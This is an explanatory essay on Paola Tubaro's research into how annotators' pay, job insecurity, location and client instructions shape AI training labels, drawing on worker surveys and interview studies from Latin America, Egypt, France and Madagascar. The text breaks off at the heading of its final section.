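# Paola Tubaro on How Annotators' Working Conditions Shape AI Training Data

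## Tubaro's argument and the work it describes

Most AI systems learn from data that people have produced, labelled or checked. When people are paid to do this, it is called data work. Some data workers find their tasks on platforms, websites that pass small jobs from clients (the companies and laboratories that order the work) to people whom they usually pay per task and treat as self-employed. Others work for outsourcing firms, which hire staff to carry out contracts for clients, often in another country. The sociologist Paola Tubaro studies who these people are and how they work. Throughout her writing she argues, sometimes only by implication, that what annotators (the data workers who label data) earn, how secure their work is, where they live and what clients tell them all affect the labels they deliver, and therefore the AI that companies train on those labels.

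Tubaro is a research professor at the CNRS, the French national research agency, and a professor at ENSAE, the national school of statistics, according to the SICT Doctoral School. She describes herself as an economic sociologist who uses network science, computer simulation and automated language analysis to study markets and organisations. With Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, she co-founded DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor), a research programme whose first project ran from 2017 to 2019. Its first French study received money from the trade union Force Ouvrière and a service of the prime minister's office. DiPLab has since studied data workers in Venezuela, Madagascar, Brazil and nine European countries. It then turned to Egypt, where Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, including Casilli and Tubaro, surveyed users of two platforms for *Data Work in Egypt*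 (2025).

### From a label to a model

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, use pictures of dogs to explain what labels do. Suppose a company wants software that can tell dogs from other animals. Annotators look at a large set of pictures and tag each one "dog" or "other". The pictures are the input, the tags are the output, and a learning algorithm searches for a function that maps pictures to tags. The developers then try the function on more tagged pictures, the test set, to see whether it works on new cases. In use, it returns a degree of certainty, for example 90% dog and 10% some other animal. This is supervised learning, and the three authors say it depends on the annotators, because the more accurate their tags are, the better the software can handle new pictures.

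The test set needs tags too. If annotators make the same mistake in the training and test sets, the software can reproduce the mistake and still score well.

Tagging of this sort is only part of data work, which the 2020 paper sorts into three functions. Preparation comes before training and covers making data and labelling it. For a voice assistant, some people read sentences aloud, while others transcribe the recordings or mark the speaker's mood. Verification comes once a product is on the market. One woman the researchers interviewed spent six months checking whether a voice assistant had understood its French users. She listened to clips, mostly 3 to 15 seconds long, corrected the automatic transcript and tagged any noise that might explain a failure.

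They use the term "impersonation" for people standing in for an algorithm that fails or does not exist. The founders of Julie Desk, a French scheduling assistant, answered every request by hand for eight months before they had an algorithm. They were open about it, which is not always the case. In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) report finding workers in Madagascar who watched the feeds of "smart" cameras in French shops to detect shoplifting, which the cameras supposedly did on their own. It remains unclear how common this is. In *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) found that impersonation was rare in Europe and mostly confined to companies' own premises.

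The functions overlap, as the 2020 paper concedes, and this matters for data quality. The transcriber's corrections helped improve the next version of the assistant, so verifying one version was also preparation for the next. Work done in place of an algorithm can also become training data. A careless answer in impersonation therefore reaches a customer first and may later affect a model, as a careless label in preparation does.

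### Whether AI will always need the work

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville argue that AI's need for annotators is permanent, or in their word "structural", which would make the effect of working conditions on training data a lasting problem. They give a different reason for each function. Preparation continues because the world changes and most applications need fresh data to keep up. Verification continues because someone has to check the output however the system was trained, even if it learned from unlabelled data. Impersonation continues because companies will have reason to hire people as long as some can do a task more cheaply than a machine.

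The authors also argue that automation has changed the annotators' work without eliminating it, in response to the objection that software keeps taking over their tasks. By 2020 computers could tell a dog from another animal quite well, but clients had moved on to finer work such as semantic segmentation, in which every pixel of an image gets a category. Clients had also adopted mixed arrangements in which software labels the easy items and people label the doubtful ones.

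The claim comes with qualifications that later restatements tend to drop. It holds only while AI relies on statistical learning from data and investors keep paying for it, and it doesn't require the work to take the form of small tasks on platforms. The researchers inventoried platforms, surveyed 908 users of the French platform Foule Factory by questionnaire in 2018, and interviewed workers, clients and platform owners. This evidence shows that people were doing all three kinds of work at the time. The word "always" is an inference from how machine learning works, and the researchers say they did not treat their expectations as hypotheses to test strictly. Casilli has since gone further, judging by the title of a Soziopolis interview, *The more AI progresses, the greater the need for human labor* (2024). The condition about cost looks the most vulnerable now that language models can do some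 annotation themselves, an ability that later experiments have examined.

### The argument as a chain

Tubaro argues that pay, insecurity, location and instructions change what annotators can do and what they have reason to do. This changes the labels they produce, which in turn changes the model trained on those labels.

Working conditions can affect both what annotators are able to do and what they have reason to do. Someone with an old computer and a slow connection may be unable to do careful work even if she wants to. Someone with good equipment who is paid per picture earns more per hour by spending less time on each one, at least until the client starts rejecting the results. And someone who expects the project to be gone next week gains little by learning the client's categories properly.

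Tubaro's statements of these links are scattered over several years, and the early ones are partial. In her solo article for Global Dialogue in February 2020, *Whose Intelligence is Artificial Intelligence?*, she pointed out that some tasks need local knowledge. A voice assistant for the French market, for example, needs French voices with the country's accents and dialects. She also described workers who do not know what a task is for and cannot appeal when a client rejects their work and withholds payment. She discussed the consequences for the workers but made no claim about their labels. The joint paper that followed in April 2020 covers the last of these links, from better tags to better software, but leaves a detailed analysis of working conditions outside its scope.

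Tubaro discusses bias in *Artificial Intelligence and Man*, an undated interview with Ouishare. She calls Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru recent, which places the interview around early 2021. She says that machine learning reproduces the discrimination embedded in its data. She names the reliance on hidden workers as a second problem, but does not say that one causes the other. Later she connects workers' location with quality. For voice assistants, she says, clients look closely at where workers live and how well they know the local culture, and some tasks require a language test.

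In her article *Learners in the loop* (2022), Tubaro finds that data workers in Spanish-speaking countries are highly educated and learn a good deal on the job, but that companies fail to recognise what they know. In a talk with the same main title on 13 October 2022, she faults AI ethics charters for having no provisions to improve these workers' conditions. *Paola Tubaro Sheds Light on the Invisible Workforce Behind AI*, CREST's undated account of a talk in Buenos Aires, covers wages, invisibility and rights. None of these is mainly about data quality, but the finding about education counts against one easy explanation of bad labels, that the workers who make them lack the ability to do the job.

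Tubaro makes the argument explicitly in later, joint work. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) write that ageing computers, slow internet and frequent power cuts make Venezuelan workers more likely to make mistakes, and therefore to go unpaid. The fullest version is in the 2025 article on France, Madagascar and Venezuela, of which Tubaro is first author. One platform had capped Venezuelans' access at 10% of the tasks in an international project, partly to keep the workforce diverse and partly because it thought their work "unsatisfactory". Tubaro and colleagues attribute the quality problems to old machines and to problems with electricity and internet connections. They add that clients and platforms use the perception of poor quality to exclude some workers and pay others less.

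In the same article, the authors also link data quality to the form of the contract. European companies told them that they gave Malagasy outsourcing firms fairly stable contracts to get better data, and the authors conclude that how a platform or firm organises work seems to affect the quality of that work. They also note that what counts as quality depends on the task. A client collecting voices wants variety and volume, which a large anonymous platform supplies well, while a client who needs outputs checked wants accuracy and reliability, which a steady team is more likely to provide. So insecure work does not necessarily produce data that is worse by every standard.

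There are two reasons to be cautious about this claim. The evidence on quality consists of what companies and workers said about it, and the authors describe case studies as poorly suited to testing causal hypotheses. It is also unclear whether low pay causes poor work or the reverse. In one passage, the authors suggest that low pay may reduce productivity; in another, they say that competition and bad equipment lower quality, which in turn lowers pay. Both could be true, but then a finding that low pay and poor labels go together would not show which caused the other.

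The most direct support for the link between pay and quality comes from outside Tubaro's own papers. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, interviewed machine-learning practitioners who had bought data work from platforms and from outsourcing firms. All agreed that platforms were cheaper but that the firms delivered better data, which they attributed to teams that stay fairly stable throughout a project. This is some evidence, since it comes from people who use the data, but it compares platforms with firms as a whole and so cannot isolate the effect of pay. A course for survey researchers from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) lists pay and working conditions, along with task design, fatigue and confusion, among the things that can affect labels. The comparison with surveys is apt because questionnaire designers have long known that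 tired or hurried people answer differently.

Other researchers also describe in more detail the last step, how training data affects models. Beck's doctoral thesis at Munich on annotation bias starts from the premise that the quality of the training data limits a model's performance, however good the algorithm. Demartini, a computer scientist who works on crowdsourced data, presents a 2022 demonstration tool based on the point that classifiers make different decisions depending on who annotated their data.

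### Which errors voting can remove

Whether a bad label does lasting harm depends on whether the error is random or systematic. Random errors differ from one annotator to the next. For example, one misses a dog behind a fence and another hits the wrong key. With systematic bias, annotators tend to err in the same direction.

Clients can reduce random error by buying several labels for each item and taking the majority. Suppose three annotators work independently and each is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. All three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases, so the error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%, at three times the cost. With five annotators, the majority would be right in about 94% of cases.

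Now suppose the client instructs everyone to tag wolves as dogs. All three annotators follow the instructions and agree with each other, but the majority label is wrong for every wolf, and it would still be wrong with thirty annotators.

Real projects will usually have both shared and independent errors. Suppose a faulty instruction makes every annotator mislabel the same tenth of the pictures, and independent slips on the rest bring each annotator's accuracy down to the same 80% as before. The majority of three is then right about 87% of the time, and adding annotators cannot raise this above 90%. A client who looked only at individual accuracy could not tell this case from the first one.

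The cost of voting depends on the task. In 2020, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville reported that companies paid one or two cents to have an image categorized, under ten cents for a box drawn around an object, and a few dollars for pixel-by-pixel segmentation. These prices are now dated, and they are not the amounts workers received. Tripling the labels on 10,000 dog pictures raises the bill from $200 to $600 at two cents a label, but from $30,000 to $90,000 at three dollars, so companies are more tempted to use only one annotator for the expensive tasks.

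The working conditions Tubaro describes produce different kinds of error. A power cut in Caracas spoils one annotator's batch but not a colleague's in Madrid, so more labels will help if the client has spread the job across countries. If the client has sent the whole job to Venezuela because labor is cheap there, slow connections may degrade everyone's work in the same way. Annotators from one country may also share assumptions about what counts as rude or suspicious, and hiring more people from the same place won't correct for them. Low pay could lead to both scattered and shared errors. Hurried annotators make random mistakes, but they also tend to find the same shortcut, such as accepting whatever outline the software has already drawn around a car. Their labels would then agree almost perfectly, and a client who checks quality by counting disagreements would miss the errors.

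## What surveys and interviews with workers show

Platforms publish few statistics about the people who work through them. Global Labour University (2024) lists this opacity among the platforms' problems in an article on Venezuelan microworkers. Tubaro and her colleagues have therefore learned about pay, equipment and working habits mostly by asking workers. They posted a questionnaire on a platform as a paid task, then interviewed some of the respondents.

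Tubaro and colleagues began with a 2018 survey of workers on Foule Factory, a platform that accepts only French residents. The 908 respondents each spent about 25 minutes answering questions about their education, family, income, other jobs and platform habits, and the researchers invited 72 of them to a longer interview. Their 2020 paper uses only one survey question, which asked workers to describe their last task. The figures on French workers' incomes and education come from later publications.

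*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) combines two studies that used nearly the same questionnaire, with over 100 questions. The researchers posted it in Spanish on the international platform Microworkers in December 2020 and January 2021, and on Clickworker in spring 2022. In January 2023 they posted a Portuguese version for Brazilians on Microworkers. The article compares 220 workers in Argentina, 214 in Venezuela and 477 in Brazil, and adds interviews with 15 Argentinians, 22 Venezuelans and 15 Brazilians.

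### Pay and dependence on it

| | Argentina | Venezuela | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 41% | 63% | 43% |
| Secondary schooling or less | 31% | 15% | 44% |
| Data work is the main source of income | 31% | 75% | 34% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | US$83 | US$70 | US$112 |

Venezuelans earned the least from data work but depended on it the most. Local wages explain much of this dependence. The average platform income in Venezuela was about half the average wage of US$138 a month. In Argentina, the average platform income of US$83 was less than a seventh of the US$614 that a registered employee earned on average in 2022. Accordingly, 68% of the Venezuelans spent their platform earnings mainly on necessities, while 55% of the Argentinians saved theirs. Earnings also varied widely, and about a third of the Argentinians earned close to nothing.

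*Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce (2018)*, a study from outside Tubaro's group, found similar results among workers in ten countries on another platform, CrowdFlower. Venezuela had the largest share of workers spending more than 40 hours a week on the platform, and that share rose from 9.6% to 19.5% between the survey's two rounds.

A 2018 report by the International Labour Organization (ILO), cited in the Latin American article, found that workers on the same international platforms earned an average of US$4.70 an hour in North America, US$3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, and US$1.33 in Africa. Tubaro and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to fiercer competition among workers in poorer countries and partly to clients, who reserve some of the best-paid tasks for people who speak a certain language or live in a certain country. The averages therefore do not show that workers were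 paid differently for the same task, although many Venezuelan interviewees believed that Colombians were paid more.

The African figure looks much the same in the newest survey. Raymond and colleagues collected 639 complete questionnaires in Egypt in 2024 and found average earnings of US$1.22 an hour. They compare this with a 2018 rate of US$4.43, which they describe in one place as the average for all the ILO's respondents and in another as the average for developing countries. They conclude that hourly rates have stayed "frozen", which doesn't fit a fall from US$4.43 to US$1.22. Three in four of the Egyptian respondents needed platforms to pay their bills, and the average platform income, about US$59 a month, was 40% of the minimum wage.

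The interviews don't show that the worst-paid annotators take the least care. In their article on France, Madagascar and Venezuela, Tubaro and colleagues describe most French workers as disengaged and unwilling to spend time learning or sharing information. Data work was a sideline for over two thirds of the French workers, and the pay was too low and unsteady by French standards for it to be more. Venezuelans were paid less, but often worked full time and swapped techniques enthusiastically. Effort seems to depend more on what the pay is worth compared with the alternatives than on the rate itself. The Venezuelans' effort may not show up in their labels, since they also faced obstacles that the French did not.

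### How conditions could change the data

Casilli and colleagues link poor equipment to mistakes, but they do not explain how a power cut leads to a wrong label. Presumably some workers rush the rest of a timed task once the connection returns, or judge a picture before it has fully loaded. These mistakes harm the data only if the client misses them. If the client notices a mistake and rejects the work, the worker loses the money, but the bad label need not enter the training set.

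Workers' equipment also affects which data they produce. Many Venezuelans lack the powerful computer or fast connection that some tasks need, and some end up solving captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. This work pays between US$0.50 and US$1.50 per thousand captchas. At US$1 per thousand, a worker would have to solve 70,000 to earn the Venezuelan monthly average. Captcha answers can supply image tags for training computer vision, so some of this work also contributes to AI.

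Payment per accepted task gives workers a reason to study the client, particularly when they can't appeal a rejection. Venezuelan interviewees said they researched clients to work out what each one expected, which Tubaro and colleagues interpret as a way to make up for bad equipment. They do not say how this affects the labels, but it could make them better or worse. An annotator who learns that a client wants boxes drawn tightly around cars will draw better boxes. But if the client wants to know which posts people find offensive, an annotator who guesses the client's view will give that view instead of her own. Several annotators guessing in this way will agree with each other, and the client may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

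Workers also pass on what they have learned. Venezuelans were more likely than any other nationality in the sample to talk to fellow data workers and to join online groups, where members help each other find tasks and understand what clients want. In *Uninvited Protagonists*, Torres Cierpe and Tubaro (2025) trace this support to close local ties, weaker online ties and mixtures of the two. This help probably improves the data on the whole, because it replaces training that a platform would otherwise have to provide. But when a client combines labels by vote, the labels of workers who learned a category in the same Telegram group are not independent. French workers, the most isolated in the four countries that Casilli and colleagues compared, label more independently but have nobody to ask for help. Both effects on labels are inferences from how voting works.

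Competition rewards speed. Tasks in an international project run out, and whoever submits slowly gets fewer of them. One platform's 10% quota for Venezuelans made this worse, and it drove out people who could not submit their work before the tasks were gone. Interviewees spoke of keyboard shortcuts, bits of code and automatic translators. According to Tubaro and colleagues, workers use these tools to go faster and beat the competition. The authors make no claim about the effect on quality, which probably differs from tool to tool:

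- A shortcut that enters "pedestrian" with one key saves time and leaves the label as it was.
- The scripts that some Venezuelans wrote to get around the quota changed who got the tasks. A script that also filled in answers would be a different matter, but the authors do not report whether anyone used one.
- A translator can change the answer itself. Suppose the task is to mark sarcastic product reviews in English, and the annotators read them in machine-translated Spanish. A joke that disappears in translation will escape everyone who uses the same translator, which makes the error systematic. Without the translator, though, some of these workers couldn't do the task at all.

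Some Venezuelans also use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make an internet connection appear to come from another country. They pose as residents of neighbouring countries to see a wider and, they believe, better-paid range of tasks. Most platforms ban this, and workers who are caught can lose their account and the money in it. The authors present VPNs as one way workers cope. A reasonable inference is that the client's record of where the data came from is then wrong.

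False locations hardly matter when workers draw boxes around cars, but a Venezuelan speaker labeled as Colombian supplies the wrong accent for a voice assistant meant for Colombia. False locations also weaken checks for bias. If a client compares how Colombians and Venezuelans rate the same posts, and some of the "Colombians" are in Caracas, the two groups will look more alike than they are. The interviews show that some workers use false locations, but not how common this is.

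Even when a worker's country is recorded correctly, it can mislead, because platform workers differ from the country's general population. Women made up 64% of the Brazilian respondents but only 36% of the Venezuelans and 30% of the Argentinians, and about 70% of the workers in each country were under 35. A client who buys labels in Venezuela to learn what Venezuelans consider rude will get answers that lean towards the views of young, male and highly educated people. Tubaro and colleagues use each country's economy and women's care duties to explain who takes up data work. They do not apply this to bias in labels, but the connection follows fairly directly for any task that asks for an opinion.

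### Education and skill

The survey figures on education make it hard to blame poor data on the workers, although clients and platforms, according to Casilli and colleagues, insist that data work is unskilled. Venezuelans had the highest share of university degrees in the Latin American comparison, 63%, against 57% in the ILO's worldwide survey of 2018, yet one platform had called their work unsatisfactory. Two in five French workers had a degree, and 60% of workers in Egypt had a bachelor of science or another technical degree. The evidence is weakest for Brazil, where 44% of workers had no more than secondary schooling, but none of these studies reports that Brazilian labels were worse.

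In *Learners in the loop*, Tubaro finds that workers use significant and sometimes advanced skills, and argues that companies' failure to recognise these skills weakens workers' position in negotiations. The later article on Latin America, however, finds that Venezuelans rarely need their skills for the tasks themselves, which are repetitive. Instead, they use them to get past obstacles by researching clients, writing code, and converting their earnings through cryptocurrencies and informal brokers. The two accounts are compatible if skill means everything workers need to be able to do to earn a living on a platform.

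However, even well-educated workers may lack the specific knowledge that a task requires, and this matters for data quality. An engineering degree helps someone write a script, but it is no evidence that she can recognize sarcasm in her second language or that she knows how a particular client distinguishes a path from a road.

People acquire some of that knowledge on the job, but many leave early. In 2022 the researchers sent a second questionnaire to their earlier Microworkers respondents and found high turnover, though less in Venezuela and Argentina than elsewhere in the region. Most of the Egyptians had been on their platforms for less than seven months. When workers leave, projects probably lose what those workers have learned, although the surveys did not examine this. Clients may also not know what skills they are hiring. Some Egyptians in the focus groups thought hiding their degrees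 improved their chances of getting work, and one wondered whether to stop mentioning an engineering degree.

### Limits of the survey evidence

All these surveys recruited workers through a few platforms. They miss people who had lost their accounts or whose internet connections were too poor for them to take part, so they may understate the worst conditions. Tubaro and colleagues do not claim to have a representative sample. They write that "notions of statistical representativeness hardly apply" because nobody knows how many people use the platforms or who those people are. They can claim that their results are comparable across countries, since they asked workers in each country almost the same questions in the same way.

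Timing could also have distorted the results, because the first Latin American questionnaire went out during the pandemic. The researchers used a new round in 2022 to check for this, and concluded that lockdowns had pushed people towards data work across the region in 2021, but that by 2022 the economic pressure persisted only in Argentina and Venezuela. The published counts also vary with how the researchers pool their data. Casilli and colleagues report 283 Venezuelan questionnaires from the same two platforms, while the Latin American article reports 214, and they put the share of graduates at "over half" instead of 63%. Neither difference changes the conclusion, but the percentages are approximate.

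The answers are also self-reported, and workers gave them under the conditions that the research describes. A paid questionnaire of more than 100 questions is itself data work, so someone who earns more by finishing quickly has a reason to hurry through it. Someone who uses a VPN to appear Colombian may be reluctant to admit it to a client, and workers may also underreport practices that could lose them their accounts. The interviews help because people could explain themselves at length, but the interviewers still relied on what workers chose to tell them.

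The most important limitation for the argument about AI is that the surveys did not measure the accuracy of anyone's labels. They can show that a worker had a slow connection and believed it caused mistakes, but not how many mistakes she made or whether a colleague with a better connection made fewer.

Tubaro came closer to measuring quality in a study with Posada and Quijano, *How do platforms pay data workers?*, which analysed records from Remotasks, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Remotasks ran a programme that offered Venezuelans training, minimum hourly wages and bonuses. The platform gave the researchers each participant's hours, payments, bonuses and quality results. They found that a few people did most of the work and that the criteria for bonuses and sanctions were unclear. But the quality results are the platform's own assessments,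 and the records cover only workers on the programme. With no similar workers doing the same tasks for piece rates, the researchers could not tell from the records whether hourly pay improved the labels.

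## What instructions and workplaces show

To find out whether labels reflect the annotator's assumptions or the client's, researchers have read the instructions that clients write and watched people follow them. Surveys can't answer that question, though they can record what workers earn and how they support themselves.

The earliest cases in Tubaro's work come from France. In their 2020 paper, Tubaro and colleagues describe a task in which workers tagged tomatoes, carrots and other vegetables in pictures of salads. A 30-year-old teacher who did data work in her spare time thought the task was silly, but gathered that it was for nutrition software. An unemployed 25-year-old had no idea why anyone wanted circles around tomatoes, but supposed they must be useful to someone. In another task, which workers called "motocross", they looked for roads and tracks in photographs and noted whether the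 ground was sand, pebbles or road. Some thought it was for a video game, others for a census of racetracks. The researchers trace the confusion to clients, who vary widely in how much they explain.

They treat this as a burden on the workers and do not examine the labels, but knowing the purpose of a task helps annotators settle doubtful cases. An annotator who believes that an app will count calories has a reason to circle every slice of tomato, including the one half hidden under the lettuce. If she believes that the software only has to recognize tomatoes, she may circle only the clearest slice. Similarly, a farm track belongs in a map of roads but perhaps not in a census of racetracks. When clients don't explain the purpose, annotators have to assume one, and careful annotators may make different assumptions.

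### When location helps and when it harms

For some tasks, clients pay for the annotator's background. Many of the French respondents had recorded short sentences, or five ways of asking a virtual assistant about the weather. An assistant sold in France has to recognise French accents, the names of French towns and celebrities, and local acronyms. Almost a fifth of the respondents had anonymised CVs by removing names, birth dates and addresses and tagging the places where they had been. Conventions for job applications differ between countries, so someone who has looked for work in France has an advantage.

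*Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) extends the point from location to experience in general, arguing that living with a problem can be a form of expertise, as medical training is for someone who labels scans. Its authors also note that clients often choose annotators by quality scores and give little weight to their knowledge or experience, even for hate speech and sentiment, where the label is partly a judgement.

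The same background does harm when the material comes from somewhere else, or when a client assumes that one country's judgement applies everywhere. A French annotator may misread the layout of a Brazilian CV. French annotators who rate jokes as offensive or harmless will teach a model French standards, which is a problem if the service is global rather than French.

Where workers live is also only a rough guide to what they know. A client who opens a task only to people in France gets some workers who have never written a French CV. According to *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), which looks at data work from the client's side, clients have naive ideas about who their workers are and what they can do, and test workers with improvised qualification tasks that damage data quality.

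### Data work in Madagascar

French companies also send data work to Madagascar, a former colony where about a quarter of the population speaks French, often as a second language. During DiPLab's fieldwork there in 2021 and 2022, Casilli and colleagues interviewed 147 workers and managers of ten companies and collected 296 questionnaires from workers. In their 2025 article, Tubaro and colleagues report 215 interviews and 294 questionnaires, presumably because they counted the fieldwork differently. The team also observed work at four firms in the capital, Antananarivo.

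Home internet is expensive in Madagascar, so many people work in the offices of small outsourcing firms, which provide the computers and the connection. The firms also train and supervise their staff, three quarters of whom have had higher education. Their managers insist that the firms deliver better quality than platforms do. Poor equipment is therefore a less likely cause of bad labels here than in Venezuela, and the remaining possible causes are pay and control.

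About half of a worker's pay is a bonus that depends on performance metrics. Casilli and colleagues object that this makes incomes volatile, but they don't examine how it affects the data. The effect would depend on what the firm measures. If the bonus is based on images finished per hour, it encourages workers to rush. If it is based on agreement with the client's own labels, workers will learn the client's categories thoroughly, including any that are wrong.

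French clients keep tight control over the work and leave few middle-management posts to Malagasy staff. This probably makes the labels more consistent. It may also mean that few people in Antananarivo can tell a client that a category doesn't fit the pictures.

Control of the work can also pass through several companies. Tubaro and colleagues describe a worker in France who checked a voice assistant for an American company. The company used a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website and recruited through a Spanish subcontractor. A contractor in Italy managed the daily work. A worker who found an ambiguity in the guidelines would have had to go through several intermediaries to reach whoever wrote them.

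Much of what Tubaro's later articles report about Madagascar comes from *The problem with annotation* (2023), a DiPLab paper by Clément Le Ludec, Maxime Cornet and Antonio Casilli. She and her co-authors cite it for the small local firms and for the workers who watched French shops through supposedly automatic cameras. Le Ludec and Cornet also wrote about their investigation in The Conversation, in *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*. Their examples include outlining people in video images so that an algorithm learns to recognise a human, and correcting the output of software that reads invoices. Their main point is that French AI depends on labour in former French colonies, which explains why a French client's categories reach Antananarivo but not what happens to them there.

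### What clients write

For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada analysed 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews: 41 with data workers, six with managers and eight with machine-learning practitioners who order data work. The workers used three platforms in Venezuela or were employed by an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires that the researchers call Alamo. Miceli and Posada conclude that clients use instructions to impose their own view of the world, and that workers who depend on the income comply.

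Some of the examples are trivial, such as a set of categories in which "foreign language" meant any language except English and the only mail trucks shown were those of the US Postal Service. Others matter more. One client wanted faces sorted by race into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and, as a last resort, Ambiguous. This American scheme made no sense to many of the Latin American workers. Miceli and Posada infer that the client was thinking of groups that US law protects, and so of its own legal risk. In a task about racist images, the client told workers not to count a type of content that included an antisemitic meme about the Holocaust.

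A worker called Gonzalo described labelling hateful posts. The real posts were more complicated than the examples in the instructions, so he had to interpret them, knowing that the client would mark him wrong if it disagreed. He expected that "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently.

Workers had strong reasons to give the answer the client wanted. Instruction documents threatened to ban people and withhold their pay for poor answers. A Venezuelan with diabetes, who paid for her insulin out of her platform earnings, said that she could not risk losing the job. The platforms' checks pushed in the same direction. Miceli and Posada describe three:

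- The platform shows a worker the same item again later and treats a different answer as spam.
- It compares some of her answers with labels it already holds.
- It compares her answers with other workers' and assumes that the most common one is right.

None of these checks can reveal a mistake that the client and the workers share. An annotator who sees that a category is wrong and labels the item correctly loses accuracy points. In response, many of the workers' online groups circulate guides that help members stay with the majority.

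Miceli and Posada attribute this obedience largely to poverty and insecurity, but in their own material, Alamo's employees also deferred to the client despite having a regular wage, about US$1.70 an hour in 2019. Before a project, the team met to make sure that everyone thought "in the same way", and most of the employees said they would follow the client's interpretation when in doubt. They may have felt they had little choice, since the firm deliberately hires people from poor neighbourhoods who would struggle to find other office work. Even so, a stable job seems to have made their labels more uniform but no more reflective of their own views.

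Obedience can also be good for the data. A worker training software for self-driving cars explained that if she labelled a police car as an ordinary car, the vehicle might one day treat it as one. For a task like that, quality mostly means following the instructions closely. An engineer at a German computer-vision company defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines", which works well as long as the guidelines are right. One client's guidelines for street scenes covered sitting pedestrians but not people lying on the ground. Annotators could not have made up for the missing label by being more careful or by voting, and the client later added it.

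### What workers bring

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied how far workers' own views shape image labels, and reached much the same conclusion as Miceli and Posada did later. They spent several weeks observing and conducting interviews at two annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, according to the Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision*. In their article on Latin America, Tubaro and colleagues cite both studies for the observation that workers can barely use their own judgement, even when their feedback would improve the result.

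*How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025) reports contrary evidence. The study draws on interviews with and observations of freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms who collected and labelled images by identity, for example by demographic group or item of clothing. It found that the workers' positionality, meaning the way their social position shapes how they see things, influenced their decisions. Where the client's instructions did not address this, the results included social biases that the client had not intended.

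Both findings can hold, because instructions never cover everything. Suppose a client wants photographs of people tagged as formally or casually dressed. The instructions list suits as formal and T-shirts as casual, but don't mention the guayabera, an untucked shirt that men in parts of Latin America wear to weddings. Annotators everywhere will tag suits as formal. An annotator in Caracas will probably tag a guayabera as formal too, while one in Paris will probably tag it as casual. Moving the job from Venezuela to France would then change the guayabera labels but not the suit labels. Adding the guayabera to the instructions would make its labels the same in both countries.

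The kind of task also matters. Miceli and Posada mostly saw work in which annotators picked from a fixed set of options, while the 2025 study dealt with identity, where even fixed options leave a lot to interpretation. How the platform checks answers matters too. If it already has the client's answer for some guayaberas, workers will learn it. If it scores workers against the majority answer and most of them are Venezuelan, their assumption counts as correct and the Parisian gets a lower score.

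Workers may also guess what the client wants when the instructions leave a gap. In one Alamo project, a client asked the team to invent its own labels for vehicles in "neutral" Spanish, without Argentine idioms. The workers had more freedom than usual, and they used it to debate which words the client would consider neutral.

Some labels reflect neither the client's view nor the worker's. Two of the three Venezuelan platforms gave instructions only in English, and the third offered faulty automatic translations. One worker said that most of her mistakes involved parts of the bathroom, because what she called a shower counted as something else on the platform. The client had not meant to impose an idea of showers, and the worker was trying to follow the instructions.

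### The size of the effect

These studies show how assumptions can get into labels, and the race categories leave little doubt that they do. The size of the effect on a model is unknown, because none of the researchers compared labels made under two sets of instructions, or trained a model on each set of labels and tested both. Miceli and Posada found their Venezuelan interviewees through online worker groups and personal contacts, so people who use shared guides are probably over-represented.

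A faulty category could have little effect on a model's overall accuracy and still put people in danger. If the category affects 1% of the images, accuracy can fall by only about one percentage point, even if the model gets all of them wrong. But if those images show people asleep on the pavement, a self-driving car that relies on the model could hit someone.

In the Weizenbaum Institute's interview *Data workers* (2024), Miceli argued that workers would produce better data if they had more room to deliberate and talk to each other, but she treated the size of the effect as an open question. Her group was still trying to measure whether models perform better when clients pay workers more, employ them directly or give them instructions in their own language. She wanted figures because few engineers read or trust qualitative research.

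### Proposed remedies

Tubaro and her co-authors propose remedies mainly for the workers' sake. In 2020, they called for labour standards in AI production and more openness towards workers and the public. After later research on three continents, they doubted that reclassifying platform workers as employees would be enough. Malagasy workers already have employment contracts, but these are often short, pay is often late, and wages lag behind inflation.

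Tubaro and colleagues therefore recommend a mix of policies, including due diligence laws like France's. These laws make a company responsible for labour and human rights throughout its supply chain, including at contractors abroad. In their article on Latin America, Tubaro and colleagues add that large companies would have to audit their suppliers systematically, wherever they are. They say such laws are still applied hesitantly to technology companies, and they want standards and guidelines to help businesses comply.

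The French law was meant for large multinationals, but the firms that DiPLab studied in Madagascar worked mainly for French start-ups. The authors recognise that the rules would need adapting to reach smaller AI companies. Even then, the law would cover how clients treat workers and not what they ask for, so a company could audit its contractor, find no problems and keep sending out the same list of races.

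The other main proposal, in line with Tubaro's *Learners in the loop*, is to recognise workers' skills and experience in ways that help their careers. Recognition might improve data if it gave annotators enough standing to question an instruction, though Tubaro and her co-authors do not argue this. They also want support for workers' online groups.

Miceli and Posada aim their proposals more directly at the data. They want clients to explain what a dataset is for, pay better and invite objections. One of the three platforms invited objections by leaving room for comments. Alamo's workers said they would do a better job if they knew more about the clients' products. But explanations take time to read, and workers on platforms are usually not paid for that time. Miceli told the Weizenbaum Institute that she had seen instructions up to 90 pages long.

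## What experiments show, and what follows for human feedback

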